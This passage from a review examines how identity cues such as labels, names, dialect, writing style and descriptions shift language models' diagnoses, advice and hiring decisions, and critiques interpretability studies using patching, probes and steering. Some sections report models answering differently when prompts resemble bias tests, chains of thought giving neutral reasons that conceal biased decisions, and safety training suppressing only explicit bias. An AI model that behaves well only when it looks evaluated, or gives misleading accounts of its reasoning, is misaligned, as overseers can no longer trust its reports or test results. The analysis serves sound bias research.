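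A justified shift could therefore produce 30 diagnoses out of 30, so Gemini's result is not clear evidence of exaggeration. This is only a rough check, because a real diagnosis takes several tokens. For the 25-year-olds, GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed IIH in 20 of 30 replies for the woman and 16 of 30 for the man, a smaller shift than a fivefold change in odds would predict.

The same caution applies to a larger study of stereotypes. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 patient cases covering 18 conditions. The models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever gender has the condition more often. The shares were off by more than 20 percentage points for 10 conditions with o3-mini and 12 with DeepSeek-R1. However, each prompt produced a single case, and a model that writes about the most typical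 patient every time will exaggerate the majority's share even if it has learned the true rates. Docking and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The difference in emergency referrals is harder to justify. IIH is more likely in a young woman with these symptoms, which makes a tumor or clot somewhat less likely but still a serious possibility. In the Berlin study, about a quarter of the women with papilledema had a cause other than IIH, such as a tumor, a clot or a buildup of fluid. The consensus guidelines *Idiopathic intracranial hypertension* (Mollan, Davies and colleagues, 2018) call for a brain scan within 24 hours for patients of either sex with papilledema.

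Some medical evidence supports a smaller difference. Crum and colleagues suggest that typical IIH patients may need a scan less urgently if they have no other neurological symptoms and their vision is not in danger. Of 42 women aged 15 to 45 with obesity and no such symptoms, 40 had IIH. Men with IIH also have about twice the risk of severe vision loss, according to Lawson McLean and Moes. But the models had no information about the patient's weight and no eye examination results, and the patient already had blurred vision, so this evidence does not justify Claude's gap between 97% and 7%.

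Claude's answers also changed with age in a way the disease does not explain. It sent 7% of 25-year-old women to the emergency room but all of the 38-year-olds, even though it diagnosed IIH in 87% of the older group. *Incidence of idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) in adults and children* (Botrous, Surendran and colleagues, 2026) found that Australian rates were highest in women aged 18 to 39, a range that includes both ages.

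Wong did not compare the models with doctors, so the study cannot show which referral rate is right. It also tested only one set of symptoms in one wording. Still, the diagnoses are partly consistent with sound use of patient information. For example, Gemini never diagnosed IIH in 65-year-olds of either sex, and the disease is rare at that age.

Gender labels can also shift a model's answers in the opposite direction from real differences in prevalence. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* found that the odds of a model diagnosing anorexia were less than half as high for women as for men, although most patients are female. The models had to choose a single diagnosis for each case, so they may have chosen another diagnosis instead of anorexia, but the higher rate of anorexia among women cannot justify this result.

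### When the answer should stay the same

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. They asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. At a temperature of 0.5, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

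The lists should not change with the patient's sex in those cases, but the result does not show how much of the difference was due to sex. The study compared only male lists with female ones, and two sets of replies about the same male patient would also differ somewhat. The lists overlapped less at higher temperatures, as one would expect if random variation caused part of the difference.

Invariance is the right test of reasoning only when the label carries no information about the answer. It fits the CV experiments because Rozado assigned the names independently of the qualifications, so any consistent preference for one gender was an error. In real hiring, gender might correlate with something an employer cares about, but fairness or the law can still require the employer to treat men and women the same, whatever the evidence implies. For a patient who may have IIH, giving a man and a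 woman the same probability would be a mistake, so the better test is whether the model's answer changes in the right direction and by the right amount.

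## The same identity signalled by a label, a name or a description

Most of the experiments so far signaled an identity in only one or two ways, such as the label "You are a woman" or a woman's name on a CV. This makes word-matching hard to distinguish from stereotype association, because a change in the model's answers could come from the particular words or from what they mean. A sharper test signals the same identity in several ways and compares the effects. For example, a user could write "I am a Muslim", give the name Mohammed or mention praying five times a day. Researchers call each signal a cue.

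| Explanation | One group, several cues | Several groups, one kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| Word-matching | Each cue has its own repeatable effect | Effects can differ, because the words differ |
| Stereotype association | Effects are similar | Effects differ in line with beliefs about the groups |
| Prompt noise | No stable pattern | No stable pattern |

Stereotype association predicts that a label, a name and a description will have similar effects only if the model recognizes the group from each of them. A model that doesn't connect a name with a religion can't apply a stereotype about that religion, so a difference between the effects of the name and the label would not be evidence of word-matching.

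Cues also carry unintended information, such as the age or class that a first name suggests. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others, and that Jean is a woman's name in English but a man's in French. Descriptions have the same problem, since a burka signals both religion and gender.

### Six cues for ten personas

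*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* gives the most direct warning against relying on a single cue. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, with users who differed in age, gender or race. Six cues signalled the user's identity: an explicit statement or a name, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and an earlier conversation, which came from either a real person or another model. The eight tasks included giving medical, legal and salary advice, judging personal disputes and writing about political issues.

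Answers under different cues had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most of that agreement probably comes from differences between the questions. A model will advise seeing a doctor about a serious symptom under any cue, so the correlation can stay high even if the gaps between groups change completely.

The gaps between groups changed with how identity was signalled. The researchers tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute, at a significance level of 1%. They found differences in 20 combinations when users stated their identity in their own message, in 9 when the cue was a real person's earlier conversation, and in 1 when it was a name in the system prompt. Twenty-four independent tests at that level have a 21% chance of producing at least one false positive, so the names may have had no effect.

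Random variation between runs cannot explain 20 significant results out of 24, but the study did not include an arbitrary statement, such as "I am left-handed", for comparison. The results are not clear evidence of word-matching either. A name in the system prompt does not imply that the user wants an answer tailored to their age, but the researchers suggest that the model may assume this when users mention their age before asking a question.

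### Whether the model recognizes the cue

A name may also have no effect because the model does not connect it with any group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for advice on health, law and salaries, in cases where the user's race and gender should not matter. One cue was the dialect African American Vernacular English, which changed "I have had unexplained weight loss" to "I done had unexplained weight loss". They also asked the models to infer the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models identified the user as Black when the cue pointed to a Black user.

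| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

Researchers have used all four cues to stand for the same group, but they clearly do not give the models the same information.

The third model, OLMo 2 7B, never identified anyone as Black from dialect, yet its advice changed more with dialect than the other models' advice did. Its average outcomes for users writing in the dialect were 4% and 8% higher on two tasks and 8% lower on the third. This is good evidence that wording can affect advice without the model recognizing a group, although a model's reply to a direct question may not reveal every association it has. The comparison was with standard English, so the result is not evidence of a difference between Black and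 White dialects.

Tonneau and colleagues also measured how much each cue shifted the answer to each prompt, compared with the answer without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, but the shifts for one group under different kinds of cue had a correlation of only 0.66. The kind of cue therefore seems to matter more than the group, whereas stereotype association predicts the opposite.

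Part of the 0.98 comes from the method, however. Let a and b be the average answers under two cues and c the average answer without one. If no cue has any effect and all three averages contain independent random errors of the same size, the error in c still appears in both a − c and b − c, so the correlation between the two shifts is:

var(c) / (var(a) + var(c)) = 1/2

Averaging over many names reduces the errors in a and b, which brings the correlation closer to 1. Dialect had only one version of each prompt, so its correlations would be lower for this reason alone.

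The direction of the gaps also changed with the cue. For 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender gaps. The researchers also estimate that, if the majority of cues is right, a test with a single cue would get the direction of the racial gap wrong 32% of the time. This estimate is less informative, because seven cues pointing in random directions would disagree with their own majority 34% of the time on average. Many of the gaps for names and conversations were close to zero, so their direction could easily be due to chance.

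### What an earlier conversation carries

Earlier conversations can change a model's advice even if the model learns nothing about who the user is. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, health and other matters to the end of thousands of real conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's age, gender, ethnicity or other attributes did. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma 3 12B suggested for two users.

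| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added at least $173 to the difference, and changing the group added at most $25. In Llama 3.1 8B, conversations about luxury travel led to higher suggested salaries, and conversations about job hunting led to lower ones.

Different groups discuss different topics. Younger users were more likely to talk about looking for work, so they could get lower suggestions without the model inferring their age. Some of the nine gaps in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* may also reflect the topics that a few people happened to choose, because the study used only five conversations per persona and did not control what they were about.

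### Descriptions that avoid the label

ImplicitBBQ replaces identity labels with descriptions of how people look or what they do. In its opening example, Llama 3.1 8B declined to tell a joke about Muslims and terrorism. It also declined when the request mentioned Mohammed instead of Muslims, so the refusal did not depend on the word "Muslim" alone. But it told a joke about a "person who prays 5 times a day" and terrorism. The example doesn't show whether the model connected this description with Muslims, and the link to terrorism came from the request.

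The main experiment, which is more informative, adapts BBQ, a set of questions that test whether models fall back on stereotypes when they lack the information to answer. In one question, an old man talks to a younger man in a park, and the model must say which of them has trouble remembering things. The correct answer is "unknown". Vedula and colleagues rename the two men Person A and Person B, and add separate sentences describing one as having wrinkles and the other as having smooth skin. They started with 140 such descriptions and kept the 60 for which people largely agreed on which group was being described.

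An earlier version of Vedula and colleagues' paper, with 64 descriptions, reports each model's scores. The table shows their averages over eight open models.

| | Label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly answered "unknown" | 88% | 27% |
| Bias score | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Guesses that fit the stereotype | about 71% | about 72% |

The last row follows from the definition of the bias score. If s is the share of guesses that fit the stereotype, then:

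bias score = share of questions with a guess × (2s − 1)

label: s = ½ × (1 + 0.05/0.12) ≈ 71%

description: s = ½ × (1 + 0.32/0.73) ≈ 72%

Vedula and colleagues emphasize that bias was more than six times as high with descriptions as with labels. By this rough calculation, nearly all of the increase came from models guessing more often instead of abstaining. When models did guess, they favored the stereotype about equally in both versions, as stereotype association predicts.

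When the researchers added irrelevant descriptions, such as having a blue pen, every open model was still right at least 93% of the time, so an extra sentence alone was not enough to make the models guess. But the researchers did not test labels in the same format, as in "Person A is old". A separate sentence about someone's wrinkles may look like a clue the model is supposed to use. BBQ has also been public since 2022, so models may have learned from their training text that "unknown" is often the right answer to its questions. Either effect could explain part of the difference between labels and descriptions.

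Three closed models did better on a smaller set of questions. When the questions used descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 80% of the time, Claude 4.5 Haiku 69% and GPT-5-mini 42%. GPT-5-mini's average bias score was zero, but only because its guesses favored stereotypes about regions (0.36) and went against those about religion (−0.19) and gender (−0.18).

Caste had by far the highest bias score in the open models, at 0.59. According to the newer version of the paper, adding an instruction to be fair and five worked examples cut overall bias by 79% when a description signalled the identity, but bias about caste remained four times as high as any other kind. The overall improvement fits the idea that the models' main failure was answering when they should have abstained, since worked examples can show when "unknown" is the right answer.

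### Whether safety training explains the difference

Companies train models to avoid prejudiced statements. If that training mostly uses prompts that name a group, a model may learn to avoid such statements when a prompt contains a label, while keeping the underlying associations. ImplicitBBQ cannot confirm this because it did not compare models before and after the training.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made that comparison for Llama 3 70B. In the explicit test, the model rated statements that linked "black" with negative traits, guilt or weapons. It agreed 49.6% of the time before safety training and 8.1% after. In the implicit test, the model matched "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". It matched "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time before safety training and 91.4% after, where 50% would be neutral. *Explicit vs. Implicit*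 (2025) reports that longer training of two small Llama 3.2 models reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias about the same.

Both results support the explanation, because the training reduced bias only when the test was explicit. The rise to 91.4% is weaker evidence about race, since "black" is also a color, and the score was almost the same (93.6%) when the prompt was clearly about colors. Sun and colleagues argue that the trained model overlooks race in the ambiguous prompts, so its safeguards don't take effect. But if the model reads "black" as a color, matching it with "revolver" is not a judgment about Black people.

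Names that clearly suggested race, such as DeShawn and Jake, lowered the trained model's score to 38.5%, meaning it leaned against the stereotype. The safeguards therefore seem to depend on whether the model recognizes a group, not just on whether the prompt contains a label. The refusal to joke about Mohammed is also consistent with this. A better test would give ImplicitBBQ to the same model before and after safety training, and also ask it which group each description suggests.

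### Refusals for personas with similar meanings

Older models sometimes reacted very differently to two labels for nearly the same group. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) found that Gemma 7B refused 29% of requests when given the persona of a "black person" but only 3% when given that of an "african-american person". On questionnaires about attitudes, GPT-4 refused five times as often with the "black person" persona as with the "african-american person" persona, and three times as often with "homosexual person" as with "gay person".

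These are striking examples from a list of 162 personas, and the labels are not perfect synonyms. "African-American" refers to people from one country, and "homosexual" sounds more clinical than "gay". But no plausible belief about the two groups would justify refusing nearly ten times as often for one label. This is the clearest case here of a response that depends on the words. The difference is in how often the model refuses, and it does not show that the model would reason differently under the two labels. It could still distort a reasoning test like the one by Gupta and colleagues, which counted refusals as errors.

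### Writing style and signatures

People can also signal their identity by how they write. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, collected 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in a feminine and a masculine style. The feminine style used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I". The masculine style was more direct. One feminine version began "Could you possibly help us out by drafting", while the masculine version told the model to write the letter.

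The four models tested, including GPT-4 and Gemma 2, tended to respond to the feminine style with simpler text. GPT-4's responses were also less formal. In a second experiment with GPT-4, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The names had no significant effect, but the style still did. For job applications, the average reading level was about US grade 13.3 with the feminine style and 13.7 with the masculine one. The responses did not differ significantly in length.

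Van Koevering and Field worry that simpler documents could put women at a disadvantage at work. This could happen, but a simpler letter is not necessarily worse. When GPT-4 judged which of two authors seemed more competent, 67 of 103 comparisons were ties, while the masculine style won 25 and the feminine style won 11.

The effect may also be unrelated to gender. A request to write something "together" invites a chatty reply, and in the paper's example the model offers to help before it starts the draft. If the scores included such remarks, the response would seem simpler even if the letter were the same. The rewriting was also uneven, with people rating the realism of the feminine prompts at 3.35 out of 5 and the masculine ones at 4.33. The researchers checked whether models were just copying the complexity of the prompt and found only weak relationships, but these could still produce a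 small average difference.

The study is therefore better evidence for an effect of writing style than for an effect of perceived gender. The comparison with names is also uneven, because a signature specifies how the letter should end, not who is asking for it. Names can matter in other tasks. In Rozado's CV comparisons, for example, models favored women even when only a name indicated gender.

### Prompts that look like bias tests

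The wording of a test can change the amount of bias it finds, even when the cue stays the same. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested which pronouns six open models associated with physical attributes such as long hair or a mustache. They varied whether the prompt gave an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. For example, one prompt asked for the "word" that comes to mind, and another asked for the "gendered pronoun".

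Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. "They" became more likely even though a literal reading of "gendered pronoun" would favor "he" or "she". Mentioning gender changed most models' answers more than the instruction did, although it hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the measured bias changed and sometimes reversed.

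They do not claim that the models know when someone is testing them. A simpler explanation is that the models have learned that text discussing gender bias uses neutral pronouns more often than other text does. Either way, a low bias score on a test that mentions gender openly may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. The same doubt applies to the low scores for labels in ImplicitBBQ, because those questions came from a well-known bias test.

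## What an identity label changes inside the network

The experiments described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Even tests that signal one identity through several cues often can't show whether the model is matching words or associating the identity with a stereotype. With open models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations. They have traced how a persona word influences the answer and altered a model's representation of an identity to see whether its decisions change.

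### Layers and activation patching

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so the list for one token can include information from earlier tokens. It consists of many attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions it draws information from. The second, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the list at each position separately. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) writes a layer's output as the sum of its input, the attention result and the MLP result. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A component's activations are the numbers it produces for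 a particular prompt.

Activation patching tests whether a component matters by copying its activations from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a question with one persona, such as "You are a good student", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the same question with "You are a bad student".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the first run. The model recalculates everything that depends on it.
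4. Measure how far the correct answer's score or probability moves toward its value in the first run.

If the answer changes, the component carries some of the difference between the two prompts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenter changes the component while keeping the prompt fixed.

### Tracing a persona word

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) applied this method to Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model, and checked the main results on two slightly larger models. They used about 14,000 MMLU questions and 16 personas, each formed by putting one word before "student". Four words were racial or national (Asian, Indian, African, British), four were colors (White, Black, Brown, Yellow), four were positive (good, intelligent, bright, sharp) and four were negative (bad, dull, stupid, dumb).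 The model had to answer without first writing out a chain of thought.

On average, the correct answer's probability was 0.0027 (about a quarter of a percentage point) lower with the negative words than with the positive ones. The difference is small, but with so many questions it is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The racial and color words showed no consistent pattern.

For the patching, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of personas. They also published how often only one persona in each pair got a question right, which makes it possible to run McNemar's test. Here are five of the pairs:

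| First persona / second persona | Only first right | Only second right | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| good student / bad student | 272 | 245 | −1.19 |
| good student / sharp student | 71 | 72 | 0.08 |
| White student / Black student | 188 | 157 | −1.67 |
| helpful assistant / Asian student | 262 | 227 | −1.58 |
| helpful assistant / White student | 300 | 246 | −2.31 |

Only the last pair passes the usual threshold of 1.96, and it would not be significant after correcting for ten tests. Changing "good" to "bad" affected whether the model was right on 517 questions (3.7%), but the gains and losses nearly canceled out. The model got about half of the questions right, so its top answers were probably nearly tied on many of them, and a tiny change could switch its answer.

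To measure the effect of patching, Poonia and Jain subtracted the average change in score across all four options from the change in the correct option's score. For example, if patching raised the correct option's score by 0.6 and the average by 0.1, the effect would be 0.5. The MLPs in the first few layers and the attention in the middle layers had the largest effects across the ten pairs.

The early MLPs had almost no direct effect on the answer, so their influence had to pass through later components. Patching the first MLP at the persona word alone worked nearly as well as patching it at every position. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs turn the persona word into a richer representation of its meaning, which the middle attention layers then use. They also identified a few attention heads that attended more to racial words than to other persona words. When they replaced the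 early MLP activations for "Asian" with those for "good", these heads attended to the word much less.

The location of the early effect is expected, because the prompts in most pairs differ by a single token, and information about the difference can reach later positions only through attention to that token. Swapping two meaningless words might well produce a similar map, but the study did not test this.

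The choice of questions also limits what the patching shows. For each pair of personas, Poonia and Jain patched only questions that the first persona got right and the second got wrong. Activations from the "helpful assistant" run improved the Asian and White students' answers, and they took this as a sign that the patched components introduce a harmful bias. But they had chosen questions that the assistant got right and the student got wrong, so an improvement was almost inevitable. On the 227 questions that only the Asian student got right, the same patch would probably have made the answers worse. These pairs also change "assistant" to "student", so the effect is not due to the racial word alone.

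### Whether processing meaning rules out word-matching

The best evidence that the model responded to meaning is that patching had noticeably less effect for "good" and "sharp", which both describe a capable student, than for most other pairs of words. This held in all three models. The two words also led to different results on only 143 questions. If each word triggered its own response regardless of meaning, there would be no reason for these two to have such similar effects. The pattern was weaker for "dumb" and "bad", which led to different results on 492 questions, almost as many as "good" and "bad".

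This is evidence against the simplest form of word-matching but not against a more flexible one. Models learn what words mean largely from the words around them, so "good" and "sharp" may have similar representations because they appear in similar passages. A model could then match a group of related words to a familiar kind of answer. Calling the representation "semantic" does not settle whether the model reasons with it or only associates it with other text.

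Evidence that a model processes a label's meaning does not show that the label should affect its answer. A model may represent "Asian" in detail, but the correct answer to a chemistry question is the same for an Asian student. "Bad student" is a harder case because it describes ability, and the model may be imitating a student who gets things wrong. Role simulation and stereotype association both require the model to process the label's meaning, so finding where that happens in the network does not show which one is occurring.

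### What patching can show about cause

A successful patch shows that changing a component is enough to change the answer on the prompts tested. Other components may also carry the identity's effect, and the patch doesn't explain why training created this one. Inserting almost any foreign activation can disturb a model, so without a control, the result may not even show that the identity was responsible. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes two useful controls. One uses replacement activations from a prompt with the same structure but different tokens, and the other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads. The real patch has to have a larger effect than either control.

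A failed patch is also hard to interpret, because several components may carry the same information. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that patching one layer could change the gender of patients in model-written medical cases, but had less effect on their race. Patching several neighboring layers together worked better for race, which suggests that the model spreads information about race across more layers. Researchers who patched only single layers could have concluded that race hardly mattered.

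A model may also contain information that has little influence on what it does. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested Mitral 7B on predicting how groups of Americans answer opinion surveys. One attention head's arrangement of the groups correlated with the arrangement of their real opinions, at 0.33 to 0.67 across six types of group. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, compared with a total error of about 0.37.

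Patching that head alone never produced a significant shift in the right direction. For groups defined by race and religion, it consistently moved predictions slightly the wrong way. Patching all 32 heads in the same layer did produce a significant shift in the right direction for groups defined by race and political ideology (p = 0.002), although the head's map of those groups was among the less accurate. The model evidently contained information about the groups that mostly did not affect its predictions.

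### Chain of thought and gender bias

The gap between what a model represents and what it uses also matters for chain of thought, which might lead a model to set a stereotype aside or might change only the final answer. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) examined which happens in five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It used four sets of multiple-choice questions about gender. Each question had a stereotypical answer, an answer that reversed the stereotype and an option such as "cannot be determined". The last option was always correct, so accuracy was how often a model abstained. The bias score was the share of stereotypical answers minus the share of reversed ones.

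The table shows how abstention and bias changed in two models when the prompt added "Let's think step by step".

| Questions | Llama 3 8B: abstention | Llama 3 8B: bias | Mistral 7B: abstention | Mistral 7B: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 43% → 76% | 0.24 → 0.06 | 64% → 95% | 0.14 → 0.00 |
| SocioEconomicQA | 22% → 31% | 0.24 → 0.21 | 65% → 79% | 0.21 → 0.11 |
| StereoSet | 32% → 40% | 0.15 → 0.20 | 60% → 60% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
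| CrowS-Pairs | 46% → 48% | 0.04 → 0.07 | 69% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.04 |

Chain of thought helped a great deal on BBQ but did not reliably reduce bias elsewhere. The results for the other three models, all from the Qwen family, are less trustworthy. For Qwen2.5-7B with chain of thought, the main text gives an abstention rate of 97% on BBQ and the appendix gives 55%. Some of the bias scores are impossible under the paper's definition. A model that abstains 98.5% of the time can't have a score above 0.015, but the main text gives 0.118. The researchers stopped every chain of thought after 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which may have cut off QwQ, the one model trained to reason at length, before it reached a conclusion.

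Pearman and colleagues then examined attention heads in the Qwen models. Certain clusters of heads attended more to the option the model chose, whether it was the stereotypical answer or the reversed one. When the model abstained, their attention was balanced. Chain of thought made attention more balanced overall. But the researchers measured attention after adding the model's answer to the prompt, so a head that simply attends back to the chosen option would produce the same pattern. They did not patch the heads to see whether the answers changed.

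Pearman and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict the model's answer from its activations. Most of the probes did this well, with or without chain of thought, and in layers with little biased attention as well as in those with a lot. The researchers conclude that gender bias remains embedded in the model and that chain of thought hides it only superficially, but the probe results don't justify so strong a claim. According to the appendix, the activations came from the answer token itself, so a successful probe may show only that the model represents the answer it has just given. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of leakage could have inflated the scores.

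Finally, they argue that the apparent gains came from the models' earlier exposure to the datasets. Abstention was highest on BBQ, and some chains of thought copied text word for word from another version of the same question. Openly biased statements appeared only on SocioEconomicQA, which they describe as the only dataset released after the models' training data ended.

The copied text is good evidence that at least some models had seen BBQ, but familiarity doesn't explain the whole pattern. In Llama and Mistral, chain of thought raised abstention by 9 and 15 percentage points on SocioEconomicQA, at least as much as on the older StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. SocioEconomicQA also contains blunt questions with no story, such as who consistently misses bill payments, and these may elicit biased statements whether or not they are new. Comparing BBQ with newly written questions in the same format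 would better test the effect of familiarity.

### Removing an identity from the calculation

If a model's representation of race or gender affects its decisions, removing that representation should change them. Researchers usually look for a direction in the activations that separates two groups, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for validity and plausibility. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and gender, then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

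new activation = v + (b − v·u)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction as a unit vector, v·u is how far v extends along u, and b is the midpoint. The edit changes only the component of v along u.

They tested the method on models that screened résumés. In simple tests, an instruction to avoid discrimination removed nearly all bias. When the prompt also described a real company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. The models' chains of thought gave neutral-sounding reasons and did not reveal the bias. In the open models, the edit typically reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. It lowered MMLU scores by less than half a point in two models and by 1 to 3.7 points in the Gemma 3 models.

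In one version of the test, Karvonen and Marks removed other signs of identity from the résumés and added membership in a college alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones. This also produced a racial gap. Editing out the race direction reduced the gap, even though that direction came from a separate set of invented scenarios. If the college names had affected the decision only as familiar words, removing a general representation of race should have made little difference. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but the result is some of the best evidence that different words can affect a decision through a shared representation of a group.

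In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after companies trained them to follow instructions. This training increased the advantage of female and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. In Olmo-3-32B, it barely changed the labels' contribution to the decision in early layers, but the contributions diverged in deeper layers. The researchers measured these contributions without intervening on them, but the results fit the idea that a model represents a label early and connects it to a decision later.

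Removing one identity without disturbing others is harder. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave models conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa, and then asked for five films. In Mistral 7B, suppressing the gender direction lowered the share of films associated with the user's gender by 17 percentage points and left race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the race direction also reduced age-associated films. Suppressing a random direction in Qwen3-8B had almost no effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the changes. But the strongest edits did much more than delete the direction, and Yan and colleagues could not separate a user's identity from the topics that hinted at it.

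### Steering a decision

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found a direction for expertise by contrasting statements from experts and beginners. In a hiring task, steering Gemma-2-2B toward expertise raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and steering it away lowered the rate to 25%. Labels for race, gender and income shifted some models' activations along this direction when users asked professional questions. However, names that signaled race and gender did not significantly change hiring rates.

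Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behavior underestimate bias. But an internal difference is not unequal treatment in a task where the decisions stay the same, though it could matter in another task. Steering can also change decisions through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%, even though without steering, the candidates it rejected often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted. When Van Koevering and Field steered a small Llama model toward a feminine or masculine writing style, the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths, because the style was entangled with features the model needs for writing in any style.

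*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compared steering with ordinary changes of wording. When Llama 3.1 8B judged loan applicants, labeling them female instead of male lowered the predicted chance of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points. Steering toward "female" lowered it by 5.1 points, and using names that belong almost entirely to one gender lowered it by 4.3. The steering figure depends on how strongly the researchers steered the model, so the sizes are not strictly comparable, but steering pointed to an effect that was mostly absent when only the explicit label changed.

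The result was different in the courtroom test, where four models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a short statement. Steering toward "Black" raised conviction rates in all four, by 2 to 20 points, whereas describing the defendant as Black in the prompt lowered them by 6 to 15 points. An explicit label may trigger a learned caution about race that steering bypasses. Someone who measured only the steering effect would have been wrong about how all four models treat a defendant whose race is stated.
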